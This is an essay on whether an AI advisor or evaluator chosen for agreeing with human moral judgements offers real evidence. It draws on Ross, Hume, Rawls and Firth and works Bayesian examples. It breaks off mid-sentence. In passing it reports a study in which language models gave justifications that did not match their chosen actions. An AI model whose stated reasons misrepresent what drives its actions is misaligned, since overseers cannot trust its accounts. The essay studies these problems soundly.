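# Circularity in trusting evaluators and advisors for their agreement with human judgements

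## The question and the terms needed to state it

People often choose whom to ask for a second opinion on a hard question by looking at past agreement. They pose cases on which they already have a view, see who gives the same answers, and then trust that person, institution or computer program with further questions. A problem of circularity arises when they ask the advisor whether their own views were right. If the advisor approves and they cite the approval as support, it is unclear whether they have gained a reason or only heard their own opinion again. Philosophers have worried about related problems since antiquity. The problem also comes up in AI research, where developers often grade a system by how closely its answers match human judgements.

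Suppose a panel believes that people should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. To choose among several AI systems, it gives each one ten cases about promises that the panel's members have already judged, and picks a system that matches their verdicts on all ten. It then asks that system whether the principle itself is right, and the system says yes. What has the panel learned?

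Philosophers dispute this principle. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) supposed that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, with all other consequences equal. He did not think anyone would find it self-evident that one ought to break the promise. He thought only "a much greater disparity" would justify that, as when someone misses a trivial appointment with a friend to prevent a serious accident. Utilitarians such as G. E. Moore held that the right act is whichever produces the most good. Ross reports their reply that the other consequences are never equal. Keeping a promise strengthens people's confidence in promises by an amount x, and breaking one weakens it by an amount y, so the comparison is between 1,000 + x and 1,001 − y, and keeping the promise produces more good. Ross answered by supposing that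 the immediate good of breaking the promise is 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is as small as you like. Even after subtracting y, breaking the promise produces z more good than keeping it, so the utilitarian has to recommend breaking it. Ross did not believe that we think about promises in that way.

So the dispute is about how to judge a very small margin that already accounts for the side effects. Intelligent people disagree about it, and the panel has good reason to want a second opinion.

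### The panel and its advisor

An *advisor* is any person or AI system whose verdicts others rely on. An advisor whose job is to score or grade things is usually called an "evaluator". *Specified values* are judgements or principles that people already hold and later ask an advisor to confirm, such as the panel's promise principle. The ten cases are *selection cases*, because the panel checked the advisor's agreement on them before trusting it. *Held-out cases* play no part in choosing or training the advisor. Ross's story of two dying men would be one if the panel did not use it for either purpose. The men are alone together, one has made the other a promise, and nothing either of them does can affect anybody's confidence in promises. The advisor's final yes is its *endorsement*.

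The panel may have picked a *tracker* or a *mimic*. A tracker gives verdicts that depend on what is right, with some rate of error. A mimic repeats what people would say, whether or not they are right. The two differ in how they would answer if the panel's principle is right and if it is wrong. Since the panel does not know which is the case, it can consider both possibilities without imagining a world with a different morality.

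If the panel's ten verdicts are right, a good tracker and a good mimic give the same ten answers, and the panel cannot tell them apart from the selection cases alone. If the panel is wrong about promises, a good tracker would have given the utilitarian answer in the 1,001-unit case, and the panel would have removed the tracker from the pool and kept the mimic. Held-out cases offer limited help because the panel marks those by its own verdicts too. A high score on them shows that the match extends past the original ten, but a competent mimic would also score well.

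The panel does learn something about its advisor from the yes. Suppose that none of the ten cases involved a promise to someone who has since died. A system that treated promises as binding only while the recipient is alive could have matched all ten and then rejected the unqualified principle. The panel now knows that it did not pick that system. But the yes is evidence for the principle only to the extent that the advisor is more likely to say yes if the principle is right than if it is wrong, and a pure mimic is equally likely to say yes in either case.

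Researchers who test language models, the AI systems that learn from large bodies of text, face a similar difficulty. It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), call this the facsimile problem. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, may illustrate it. Nearly all the models' explanations used the language of the most mature stages of moral development, regardless of the model's size or the wording of the request, and some models chose actions that did not match their stated justifications. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism". It attributes the pattern to the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, but acknowledges that this is an inference from correlations.

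The facsimile problem is slightly different from the panel's problem, though. A model could reason flawlessly from premises it absorbed from people, and its conclusions would then repeat those premises. It would pass a test for reasoning and still be a mimic on the point the panel cares about. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. Competence is a more demanding standard, but somebody still has to decide which reasons are appropriate.

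### Three things called circular

The obvious complaint against the panel is that it is circular. "Circular" can refer to three different faults, and the panel does not necessarily have all three.

A definition is circular when the term it defines appears in it. The entry on definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with an invented predicate, G. Something is G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and is G, or if it is Aristotle and is not G. The definition still settles that Socrates is G and that nothing apart from the three philosophers is. If you assume that Plato is G, the definition makes him G, and if you assume that he isn't, it makes him not G. Either assumption about Aristotle leads to its opposite. The panel would face the same problem as in Plato's case if it defined a sound judge of promises as anyone whose verdicts match those of a sound judge.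 If the panel assumes that the advisor is sound, the advisor meets the definition because its verdicts match its own. If the panel assumes that nobody is sound, the advisor fails the definition because there is no sound judge to match. The definition doesn't help the panel choose between these assumptions.

An argument begs the question when it assumes its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry quotes an example from the logician Richard Whately: unlimited free speech is good for the state because it is in the community's interest for everyone to be free to speak without limit. The premise restates the conclusion. The circle can also take more than one step, as when someone believes the Bible because it is the word of God and believes in God because the Bible says God exists.

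Circularity also arises when someone uses a source to show that the same source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Circularity* reports that Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. He will say that he is, whether or not it is true. Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) takes the senses as its main case. Suppose you want to show that they are reliable. You collect many beliefs that people formed by looking, such as that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and you check each one by looking again. None of your premises states that the senses are reliable, but you can't justifiably accept those premises without already relying on the senses in practice. Sending another person to look or setting up a camera hardly helps, because someone eventually has to use their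 eyes to read the result.

Alston called this epistemic circularity. He held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion, if people can have justified perceptual beliefs without first justifying their trust in perception. But it cannot persuade someone who really doubts the senses. He later granted that a believer in crystal balls could argue in the same way that if crystal balls are reliable, their own record can show it.

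Jonathan Vogel, a critic of theories that allow this kind of reasoning, invented a case that is closer to the panel's. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge indicates, though she has never looked in the tank or otherwise checked that the gauge works. Each time she looks at the gauge, she notes both its reading and the tank's level, for example that the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full. After many perfect matches, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If the panel's advisor is a mimic of the panel, comparing the panel's opinions with the advisor's is much the same exercise.

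Which fault does the panel commit? It helps to write its argument out.

1. The advisor's verdicts matched the panel's on ten cases.
2. The panel's verdicts on those cases were right.
3. So the advisor is a reliable judge of promises.
4. The advisor answers that the promise principle is right.
5. So the principle is probably right.

The argument contains no circular definition. Any problem lies in what supports step 2. If the panel's only ground for its ten verdicts is the promise principle, the argument assumes its conclusion and so begs the question. But the panel might have judged each case on its own. Ross thought that people come to know such principles this way, first seeing that keeping this or that particular promise is right and only later, on reflection, grasping the general rule. Such a panel relies on its own moral judgement at step 2 rather than on the principle. The argument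 becomes epistemically circular if the panel then cites the advisor's yes as proof that its moral judgement is sound, because it used that same judgement to certify the advisor.

There is also a version that is not circular. The panel is confident about the ten cases, does not ask the advisor to confirm them, and wants help only in generalising from them to a rule. That help is of little use, though, if the advisor merely generalises as the panel would have.

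### What an endorsement might support

The panel could cite the yes as evidence that people hold the principle, that the principle is consistent with their other judgements, or that it is right.

Agreement with human judgements is the right credential when the claim is only that people hold a view. Someone who wants a forecaster of public opinion looks at how well past forecasts matched public opinion, which is not circular because the check and the conclusion both concern opinion. RIET Lab, a research group that tests AI models, uses the term "moral value problem" for the corresponding question of whether a model's outputs reflect broad human moral preferences and priorities, and treats the ability to take a principle and apply it as a separate matter. Agreement here has the ordinary limits of a survey, since ten cases are few and one panel cannot stand for all of humanity. The panel also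 already knew its own view, so the advisor is useful mainly for predicting what other people would say or what the panel would say about cases it has not yet considered.

Consistency is a separate property, and the panel's agreement with an advisor is weak evidence of it, because an advisor that mimics the panel repeats inconsistent opinions as readily as consistent ones. Suppose the panel says in one case that a person should keep a promise even if breaking it would produce 50 more units of good, and in another that a person may break an equally serious promise to gain 30, and the cases are otherwise alike. An advisor that points out this conflict is useful, and the panel can confirm the conflict without trusting the advisor. Finding no conflicts would not settle who is right about promises, because a utilitarian who breaks a promise to gain one extra unit of good is also perfectly consistent.

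That leaves the claim that the principle is right, which is usually what people want the advisor to judge. A record of agreement with the panel is a reason to trust the advisor on this claim only to the extent that the panel's verdicts were right. This would not have worried Ross much. In his view, ethics has no data except the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people, and one gives up such a conviction only when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. If he is right, agreement with thoughtful people is some evidence of the truth. A utilitarian who thinks those convictions are mistaken has no reason to count the agreement as evidence, and would want a test whose result does not presuppose the principle.

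People can easily extend trust based on one of these claims to another. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that people increasingly use language models as artificial moral advisors, while existing evaluations focus mainly on whether the models can match human judgements. A good score on such an evaluation supports the claim that people hold the values in question, but someone who asks a moral advisor what to do generally wants more than an account of the values people hold.

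### Two proposals that rely on AI advisors

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out ways developers could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One of these, called deference, relies on credible AI advisors asserting that the system is safe. The advisors must be at least as reliable as human decision-makers and must consistently give judgements of that quality. Deference is most useful where developers cannot evaluate the system's safety themselves, but that is also where it is hardest to infer the advisors' reliability from their past agreement with humans on checkable questions.

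*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues for handing high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason about ethics for themselves rather than to AIs that roughly mirror human values. One of its conditions is that the AIs sometimes hold moral views that people do not. The essay advises people to get some assurance that such an AI is good at philosophy, and then to ask it whether what it endorses is objectively valuable or merely something it approves of.

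## Deciding whether agreement defines trustworthiness or only indicates it

Both proposals depend on describing the advisor favourably, as credible or as good at philosophy. People who defend their choice of advisor usually describe it in similar terms, such as sound, reliable or trusted. How much weight a trusted advisor's approval deserves depends on what they mean by "trusted".

On a *constitutive* reading, being trusted just means agreeing with the specified values. On an *evidential* reading, it means having some further property, such as usually being right about promises, and agreement is a fallible sign of that property.

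Suppose the panel reviews twenty AI systems and counts a system as trusted if and only if it accepts the promise principle. Six systems accept it. The panel can truthfully report that every trusted system endorses the principle, but the report would be true even if the principle were wrong. A utilitarian panel could adopt the opposite rule for the same twenty systems and truthfully report that every trusted system rejects the principle. The two reports don't contradict each other, because the panels use "trusted" for different systems.

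If the definition mentions only the ten selection cases, the yes answer no longer follows from it. But calling the system trusted then means only that it matched ten verdicts, and that label gives no reason to expect the system to be right about the principle.

Now suppose that by "trustworthy" the panel means that a system gets at least nine in ten questions about promises right, and it treats the ten matches as a sign of this. A system could then match all ten and still be untrustworthy, or miss two and be trustworthy. On this reading, the advisor's yes can confirm the principle, as long as the advisor is not a mimic.

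Panels rarely write down whether they take agreement to define trustworthiness or only to indicate it, but one can ask what they would do if the advisor disagreed with them on a question. Losing some confidence in the advisor would be reasonable, just as it is reasonable to suspect a bathroom scale that shows twenty kilos less than yesterday. But if the panel would disqualify any advisor that disagreed, however good its judgement on everything else, then the panel is using agreement as a definition, even if it claims otherwise.

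Agreement can also come from the words in the question. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume observed that "virtue" and its equivalents in other languages imply praise, so nobody who understands the word can condemn virtue. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both praise heroism and prudence, yet Homer's Ulysses often lies, sometimes for no purpose, while Ulysses's son in Fénelon's version faces extreme danger rather than lie. If the panel asks whether people should be faithful to their word, anything that has learned the language will say yes, because "faithful" is already a compliment. It would be better to describe the choice between 1,000 and 1,001 units of good without praising or blaming either option.

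### Hume's true judges

Hume's main subject in the essay is beauty, and his account of who can judge it is the classic example of the problem of defining good judges. He thought beauty exists in the mind of the perceiver, not in the thing itself. But he also thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was as plainly mistaken as thinking a molehill is as high as Tenerife. To explain how some tastes can be better than others, he appealed to "true judges", whose joint verdict is the standard of taste.

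Hume's true judge has five traits. The judge has delicacy of taste, which is the ability to notice qualities that are faint or mixed with others, has practice in the art in question, and has compared many works. The judge is also free from prejudice, which means setting aside friendship or enmity with the author and taking the point of view of the intended audience. Finally, the judge has enough good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. Hume thought such people were rare.

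Hume's critics object that he defines good art as what true judges approve and true judges as people who can recognise good art. If so, nobody can apply either definition without first applying the other. Hume saw that it was hard to tell true judges from pretenders. He replied that whether somebody has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about as they do other questions of fact.

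Peter Kivy tested that reply one trait at a time in *Hume's Standard of Taste* (1967), asking which traits people can recognise without already knowing which art is good. Windsor (2023) repeated the test in *Not Circular* and reached different answers on three of the five traits.

| Trait | Kivy | Windsor |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy of taste | Yes, from how sensitive someone's emotions are in ordinary life | Only with the help of works that have pleased people for centuries |
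| Practice | No, because it means practice with beautiful things | Yes, because it only takes enough works of enough kinds |
| Comparison | No, because it means comparing degrees of excellence | Yes, for the same reason as practice |
| Freedom from prejudice | Yes, from fairness in other matters | Yes |
| Good sense | Yes, from intelligence in other matters | Yes |

Windsor has the better case on practice and comparison. A critic who had compared only masterpieces would not know how much blame a bad painting deserves, so Hume can hardly have wanted critics to study only good works. On delicacy, Kivy relied on an earlier essay in which Hume noted that people with delicate passions often have delicate taste. But Hume recommended cultivating taste as a consolation for the sorrows that delicate passions bring, and Windsor infers that delicate passions do not ensure delicate taste.

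Kivy found a second problem. Suppose Smith likes a poem, Jones does not, and Smith cites a critic who praised it. Jones answers that the critic lacks good sense. Saying that someone has good sense both describes and approves of them, so Smith and Jones have only moved their dispute about value from the poem to the critic. Settling that dispute may raise another of the same kind. Windsor replies that one can measure good sense against matters of fact, but grants that this leaves open why Hume's five traits are the right ones for a critic. Hume's answer was that everybody agrees they are valuable. Against this, Windsor mentions dance music that people may appreciate best while intoxicated, and the art critic Clement Greenberg, who was known for avoiding practice with a painting before he gave his verdict.

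The same question arises about promises. The panel could establish that an advisor is patient and even-handed without consulting its own views on promises, but it would then need some reason to think that patient and even-handed advisors are more often right about promises.

### The key in the wine cask

Hume explained delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen tasted wine from a cask that was supposed to be excellent. Both said the wine was good, but one said it tasted slightly of leather and the other said it tasted slightly of iron. People laughed at both. When they emptied the cask, they found at the bottom an old key with a leather thong tied to it.

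The people who had laughed at the kinsmen didn't need a good palate to see the key in the cask, so they could check the verdicts without trusting the kinsmen or their own taste. The result went against their own opinion. Hume added that the two men's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, but harder to prove. Finding the key is therefore evidence of delicacy and not part of its definition.

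The key proves only that the kinsmen could detect leather and iron. It does not prove that the wine was otherwise good, or that a hint of leather makes wine worse. The panel could test its advisor in a similar way by giving it a long correspondence in which one line shows that the recipient of the promise had released the person who made it. If the advisor finds the line, anybody can read it and confirm the finding. This would show that the advisor notices morally important details, but not whether a promise that still binds should outweigh one extra unit of good.

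For art, Hume thought that general rules could serve the same purpose as the key. He drew the rules from observation of what has pleased people in all countries and ages, and Windsor bases his defence of Hume on this point. Some works, such as Homer's, have pleased people for many centuries, and one can find that out without first identifying any true judges. From those works people can derive rules about what counts as a merit or a flaw. Someone who notices small instances of those merits and flaws that others miss has a delicate taste, and people who have both delicate taste and the other traits can then judge new works. Windsor's example is Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, in which one disciple's receding hand is too large. A visitor who notices this has some claim to a finer eye than one who doesn't, but only some, because the same proportions might be no fault in a cubist painting.

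This removes the circle, but it makes the account depend on the test of time, which Windsor admits is not always steady. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered only in the early twentieth, which people usually credit to the critic Roberto Longhi. The test also still relies on what people in general have liked, so it is independent only of expert approval. That may be acceptable for beauty, which Hume tied to human feeling, but it is less helpful for the promise principle. A utilitarian can agree that people have admired promise-keeping for thousands of years and explain that admiration by the usefulness of a general habit of keeping promises.

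Noël Carroll, writing on Hume's essay in 1984, thought that Hume could do without the judges, because they have nothing left to do if lasting admiration and the rules drawn from it identify good art. Windsor replies that the rules pick out single merits and flaws, whereas a judge can weigh a whole work, including one too new to have a reputation. An advisor on promises would be useful for much the same reason. The panel hardly needs the advisor in cases where it has an independent test, and in the remaining cases it has to assume that the advisor's good record carries over.

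Hume did not extend this openness to correction to morals. He thought readers should make allowances for a poet's outdated customs and mistaken theories, but that a man confident of his moral standard is right to protect it and will not distort his feelings to please any writer. The panel behaves the same way when it removes every system that disagrees with its verdicts.

### Rawls's competent judges

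John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, wanted to test moral principles against the verdicts of competent judges, so he had to define those judges without mentioning the principles they held. His competent judge has at least average intelligence and knows what an ordinary intelligent person can be expected to know about the world and the results of common actions. The judge is also reasonable, which means he follows the usual standards of evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, keeps an open mind and allows for his own emotional and moral leanings. Finally, the judge has a sympathetic understanding of the conflicting interests, including those he does not share.

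Rawls wrote that neither a person's verdicts on particular cases nor the principles he professes make him competent. He contrasted his approach with ideologies that reserve moral knowledge for one race or class because of characteristics with no known connection to gaining knowledge.

Rawls also restricted which of a competent judge's verdicts count. The judge must have nothing personal to gain or lose, must have looked into the facts, and must feel certain of the verdict. Other competent judges must tend to give the same verdict on similar cases. The verdict must also be intuitive, meaning that the judge did not reach it by consciously applying a principle. Rawls added this condition to avoid the risk of circularity, because verdicts that people reached by using a principle are not a fair test of it. If the panel settled seven of its ten cases by looking up the promise principle, only the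 other three can support it on Rawls's rule.

Rawls's approach avoids a circular definition, since Ross and Moore would both have qualified as competent judges even though they disagreed about promises. But Rawls wanted verdicts on which competent judges generally agree, and they probably don't agree on the choice between 1,000 and 1,001 units. His method would have to settle the uncontested cases first, find principles that reproduce those verdicts, and then apply the principles to the hard case, but more than one set of principles may fit the uncontested cases.

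Rawls's list of traits has some moral content. A judge who considers everybody's interests sympathetically, and does not measure them by his own preferences, has already rejected the view that some people's interests count for nothing. Rawls defended the list by saying that experience shows people need such traits to come to know things. That is convincing for intelligence and knowledge of the facts, but it is harder to say what experience could show about sympathy, because ethics has no independent check on whose judgements are right. So Rawls keeps the promise principle out of the definition of a good judge, but he still relies on some moral assumptions in choosing the traits. He allowed principles to correct judgements in turn, an idea he later developed as reflective equilibrium.

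### Ideal observers

Rawls's judges are ordinary people. Scholars disagree about whether Hume's are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* lists some who take them to be ideal critics who never disagree and others who reject that reading. In ethics, Roderick Firth proposed in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) that to say an act is right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of approval. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once, has no personal stake and no partial emotions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal.

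Firth deliberately left moral knowledge off the list, because an observer who had to know what is right could not be used to explain what "right" means. The list is not circular, but a follower of Ross can accept all of it and still ask why the observer's approval matters. Suppose an observer with every trait approved of breaking the promise for one extra unit of good. Ross's follower might reasonably say that the observer was very well informed but wrong. Firth could reply that he took the traits from how people already assess moral judges, since we trust someone less when we learn that he was misinformed or had money at stake. This reply gives some reason to listen to the observer, but it doesn't show that being right is the same thing as being approved of by someone free of those faults.

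Adding a moral trait to close the gap would mean deciding the moral question in advance, through the choice of trait. In the promise case, an observer who cares only about producing the most good for everyone will break the promise for the extra unit, while an observer with a strong sense of fidelity will keep it.

If Firth's phrase "otherwise normal" means that the observer shares most people's moral reactions, it brings agreement back into the definition. If it doesn't mean that, there is little reason to expect all ideal observers to react alike. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could have all the traits Firth listed and still react differently because of how each was brought up. Firth's definition requires every ideal observer to approve of a right act, so a single dissenter would falsify the claim that the act is right. In *Ethical Theory* (1959), Brandt put the requirements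 on attitudes instead of on a perfect person. An attitude counts if it is informed, impartial, not the product of an abnormal state of mind, and compatible with a consistent set of general principles. A panel could apply these requirements to a real advisor's attitudes, and it could check whether they are informed and fit a consistent set of principles without deciding who is right about promises.

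### If people's attitudes make moral claims true

Firth's theory makes rightness depend on how somebody would react, and other philosophers also hold that human attitudes make moral claims true. These are views about morality, whereas the constitutive reading of "trusted" concerns only what a panel means by the word, and a person can accept either without the other. Still, if attitudes determine what is right, agreement with people seems a much better reason to trust an advisor, though how much better depends on which attitudes count.

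Suppose first that the promise principle is right for the panel if its members approve of it now. An advisor that repeats the panel's views accurately is then both a mimic and a tracker. It could still be wrong if it misread what the members feel. But if it said yes, the members would learn only something they could find out by asking themselves.

The advisor's own verdict might make the principle right. Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, compares Hume's critics to judges in certain common law traditions, where a ruling can help create the law it applies. If an advisor had that authority, its endorsement would make the principle right rather than be evidence that it already was. The advisor could still misstate earlier rulings, as a court can. Windsor objects to the parallel as an interpretation of Hume because, if true judges largely create the rules of art, Hume cannot also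 use those rules to identify the judges. A panel that appoints its advisor for agreeing with it has a similar problem, because it has only given its own opinion more authority.

People's attitudes also differ, and Hume thought some differences in taste are blameless. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the judges' joint verdict is the standard because it includes such differences, even though the individual verdicts do not converge. If the dispute about promises were of this kind, an advisor could accurately report what is right for the panel and be wrong about what is right for its utilitarian neighbours. Hume was less lenient about moral differences, and counted a poet's failure to condemn vicious behaviour as a real flaw in the poem.

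Counting only attitudes formed under good conditions leaves more room for error. Hume compared beauty with colour. He allowed that colour might be only a "phantasm of the senses", yet we call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight the true one, and someone with jaundice may get it wrong. On the same pattern, the promise principle could be right if people would approve of it when informed, impartial and calm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether Hume himself understood beauty this way, since he denied that verdicts of taste are true or false, but a theory of morality can still use the pattern.

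A theory of this kind may be correct without telling anyone whom to trust. Windsor reports a similar defence of Hume by Jeffrey Wieand, who suggested that true judges' verdicts might make things beautiful even if nobody had a good way to identify the judges. Windsor thinks this would leave Hume's standard useless in practice and give us no reason to believe it exists. The panel likewise has to estimate what its members would approve under better conditions, and its present verdicts are only evidence of that. Suppose in one of the ten cases the members judged that a man should keep his promise because they believed a friend was relying on it, but she had made other arrangements and would have been glad to release him. If the members had known this, they would have judged that he could break it. An advisor that gave the better-informed verdict would have been right by the panel's own standards,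 but the panel would have removed it for disagreeing.

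## Calculating how much an endorsement should change one's mind

Each time the panel removes an advisor for disagreeing, later endorsements become weaker evidence. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much weaker.

Bayes's rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, is easiest to use with odds. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 60% holds odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, in its favour. On learning a piece of evidence, that person should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

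new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The formula follows from the usual form of Bayes' rule, P(claim given the evidence) = P(claim) × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence). If you divide this by the same expression for the claim being false, P(evidence) cancels.

Suppose the panel knows that its advisor is a tracker that says yes with probability 0.9 if the promise principle is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 9. A panel that began 60% confident in the principle, or at odds of 1.5 to 1, should move to odds of 13.5 to 1, or about 93%.

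If the panel has first removed every system that rejects the principle, any system it asks is certain to endorse the principle, whether or not it is correct. Both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the panel should stay at 60%, however intelligent the system is.

Most panels choose candidates less directly, by testing them on particular cases. This makes a later endorsement likely but not certain, so the ratio has to be calculated.

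### A pool of trackers and mimics

Suppose half the systems in a large pool are trackers and half are mimics, and the panel cannot tell them apart. A tracker is right 90% of the time, and a mimic always gives the panel's answer. Each of the ten selection cases has two answers, to keep the promise or to break it. If the panel's values are right, all ten of its verdicts are right. If its values are wrong, each verdict still has a 60% chance of being right, since a mistaken principle often gives the correct answer. These numbers are illustrative, as is the assumption that mistakes on different cases are independent.

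If the values are right, a tracker matches the panel whenever the tracker is right, so it matches all ten verdicts with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If the values are wrong, a tracker matches the panel when both are right, with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and when both are wrong, with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. That adds up to 0.58 per case, so it matches all ten with probability 0.58^10, or about 0.004. A mimic matches all ten in either case.

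The panel tests one candidate drawn at random. The candidate passes with probability 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.67, if the values are right, and 0.5 × 0.004 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.50, if they are wrong. Trackers make up about 26% of the candidates that pass if the values are right, and about 0.4% if they are wrong.

The panel then asks a candidate that passed whether the values are right. A mimic always says yes, while a tracker says yes with probability 0.9 if they are right and 0.1 if they are wrong. The chance of a yes is therefore 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 1 = 0.974 if the values are right, and 0.004 × 0.1 + 0.996 × 1 = 0.996 if they are wrong.

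| Event | Probability if the values are right | Probability if the values are wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known tracker says yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| A known tracker matches all ten verdicts | 0.35 | 0.004 | 81 |
| A randomly drawn candidate matches all ten | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.34 |
| A candidate that matched all ten says yes | 0.974 | 0.996 | 0.98 |

The endorsement therefore provides no evidence that the values are right. Its likelihood ratio is slightly below 1, because the chosen system is more likely to be a tracker if the values are right, and trackers sometimes say no by mistake.

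The testing causes this. If the panel had put its question to a random, untested candidate, the chance of a yes would have been 0.95 if the values were right and 0.55 if they were wrong, a ratio of 1.73. The panel tested candidates to find an advisor it could trust, and got a less informative answer as a result. Testing raises the share of mimics among the candidates that pass, and raises it most when the values are wrong, which is when the panel most needs a tracker.

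Even more oddly, a no from the chosen system would favour the values, with a ratio of about 6.7. Only trackers ever say no in this example, and almost no tracker would have passed if the values were wrong, so the panel should conclude that it probably has a tracker that has just made a mistake. This result depends on mimics never slipping. If a mimic matches each verdict only 95% of the time and says yes 95% of the time, the ratio for a no is about 1.2, but the ratio for a yes is still only 0.99. Better trackers don't make a yes count in favour of the values either. With trackers that are right 99% of the time and mimics that never slip, the ratio for a yes is 1.00 to two decimal places.

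### What the failed candidates show

The example provides some evidence that the values are right, but it comes from the test and not from the endorsement. A randomly drawn candidate is 1.34 times as likely to pass if the values are right as if they are wrong, so a panel that began at even odds could move to about 57% confidence that they are right.

The panel can do so only if it would have counted a candidate's failure as evidence against its own values. Suppose instead that it keeps drawing candidates until one passes and reports only that one. In a large pool it will eventually find one, whether or not its values are right. Finding one therefore has a ratio of 1, and that candidate's endorsement of the principle still has a ratio of about 0.98. So someone who reads that the panel's advisor agreed with it on all ten cases and then endorsed its principle has learned almost nothing about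 whether the principle is right.

It would be more useful for the reader to know how many candidates failed. Suppose the panel tried twenty systems. It should expect about thirteen or fourteen to pass if its values are right and about ten if they are wrong. If fourteen pass, the result favours the values being right by about 4.8 to 1. If ten pass, it favours their being wrong by about 3.7 to 1. These ratios take into account that all twenty systems face the same ten verdicts. If the panel names only its winner, the reader can't tell how many passed.

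The number of systems that fail depends on how many mimics the pool contains. If two-thirds of the systems were mimics, about two-thirds would pass even if the values were wrong. A panel that doesn't know the share of mimics can't distinguish this case from one in which half the systems are mimics and the values are right.

If the panel marks held-out cases by its own verdicts, they only extend the selection. If the chosen system matches ten more cases, the chance that it is a tracker falls from 26% to 11%, even if the values are right. A held-out case is useful when a tracker and a mimic would answer it differently and the panel can find out which answer is correct. Suppose all the members misread the terms of a promise and notice only later. A mimic that copies their verdicts repeats the mistake, while a tracker probably avoids it. If the correct answer proved that the system was a tracker,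 the panel could give its ten matches a ratio of 81 and its yes a further ratio of 9. But a real system could read carefully and still copy the panel's values, so one such correct answer is much weaker evidence.

### How many mimics it takes

Nobody can look up the share of mimics in a real pool, so the following figures show how much the result depends on it. Everything else in the example stays the same, and the figures again concern a single candidate drawn at random.

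| Mimics in the pool | Ratio for matching all ten | Ratio for the later yes | Trackers among those that pass if the values are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 9 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 66 | 3.3 | 81% |
| 1% | 25 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 10% | 4.0 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 50% | 1.34 | 0.98 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.05% |

If one candidate in a hundred is a mimic, the ratio for the yes falls from 9 to 1.2. When the values are wrong, a tracker hardly ever matches all ten verdicts, so a perfect score is more likely to come from a mimic than from a tracker, even though mimics are rare. The match itself is still stronger evidence, with a ratio of 25 at 1% mimics, provided the panel tested only one candidate and would have reported a failure. If the panel searches until a candidate passes, the match is no longer evidence, and the ratio for the winner's yes falls to about 0.98.

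The ratio also depends on the number of selection cases. When half the pool are mimics, the later yes has a ratio of 1.42 after one case, 1.12 after three and 1.02 after five. Each added case removes more trackers and no mimics, so a longer test makes the later yes less informative, although longer tests are normally better.

A panel can still learn a great deal from a candidate's agreement if it has good reason to think that its pool contains almost no mimics. That reason has to come from something other than the agreement.

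### Glymour's condition

Scientists also use a theory to help test itself, and some of those tests are sound. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher of science Clark Glymour tried to explain when they are. He called the practice bootstrapping. A scientist uses parts of a theory to calculate, from observations, quantities that nobody can observe directly, then checks whether they fit a hypothesis from the same theory. Glymour required that the calculation not guarantee a favourable result "regardless of what the evidence might have been", as quoted in Rosenkrantz's *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*.

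Glymour's example was the hypothesis that planets farther from the centre of motion take longer to go round. In Copernicus's astronomy, observations fix the relative sizes of the orbits. Venus strays farther from the sun in the sky than Mercury does, so its orbit must be larger. The hypothesis then predicts that Venus takes longer to go round, and observation confirms it. If Mercury had taken longer, the two planets would have been a counterexample. In Ptolemy's astronomy, observations do not fix the sizes of the orbits, so astronomers assumed the hypothesis and used it to order the planets by distance. If they had then announced that more distant planets take longer, they would have been repeating their assumption.

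A panel that admits only systems that accept its principle is in the same position as the Ptolemaic astronomers. It chose its advisors for accepting the principle, so they agree with it because of how they were chosen. A panel that tests one candidate, and would have published a failure, is closer to the Copernicans.

Rosenkrantz argued that Glymour's condition is really a piece of Bayesian reasoning. Write h for the hypothesis, T for the background theory and e for the evidence. Glymour's examples then come to two requirements: that e is certain given h and T, and that e is less than certain given T alone. Rosenkrantz thought it natural to relax this to

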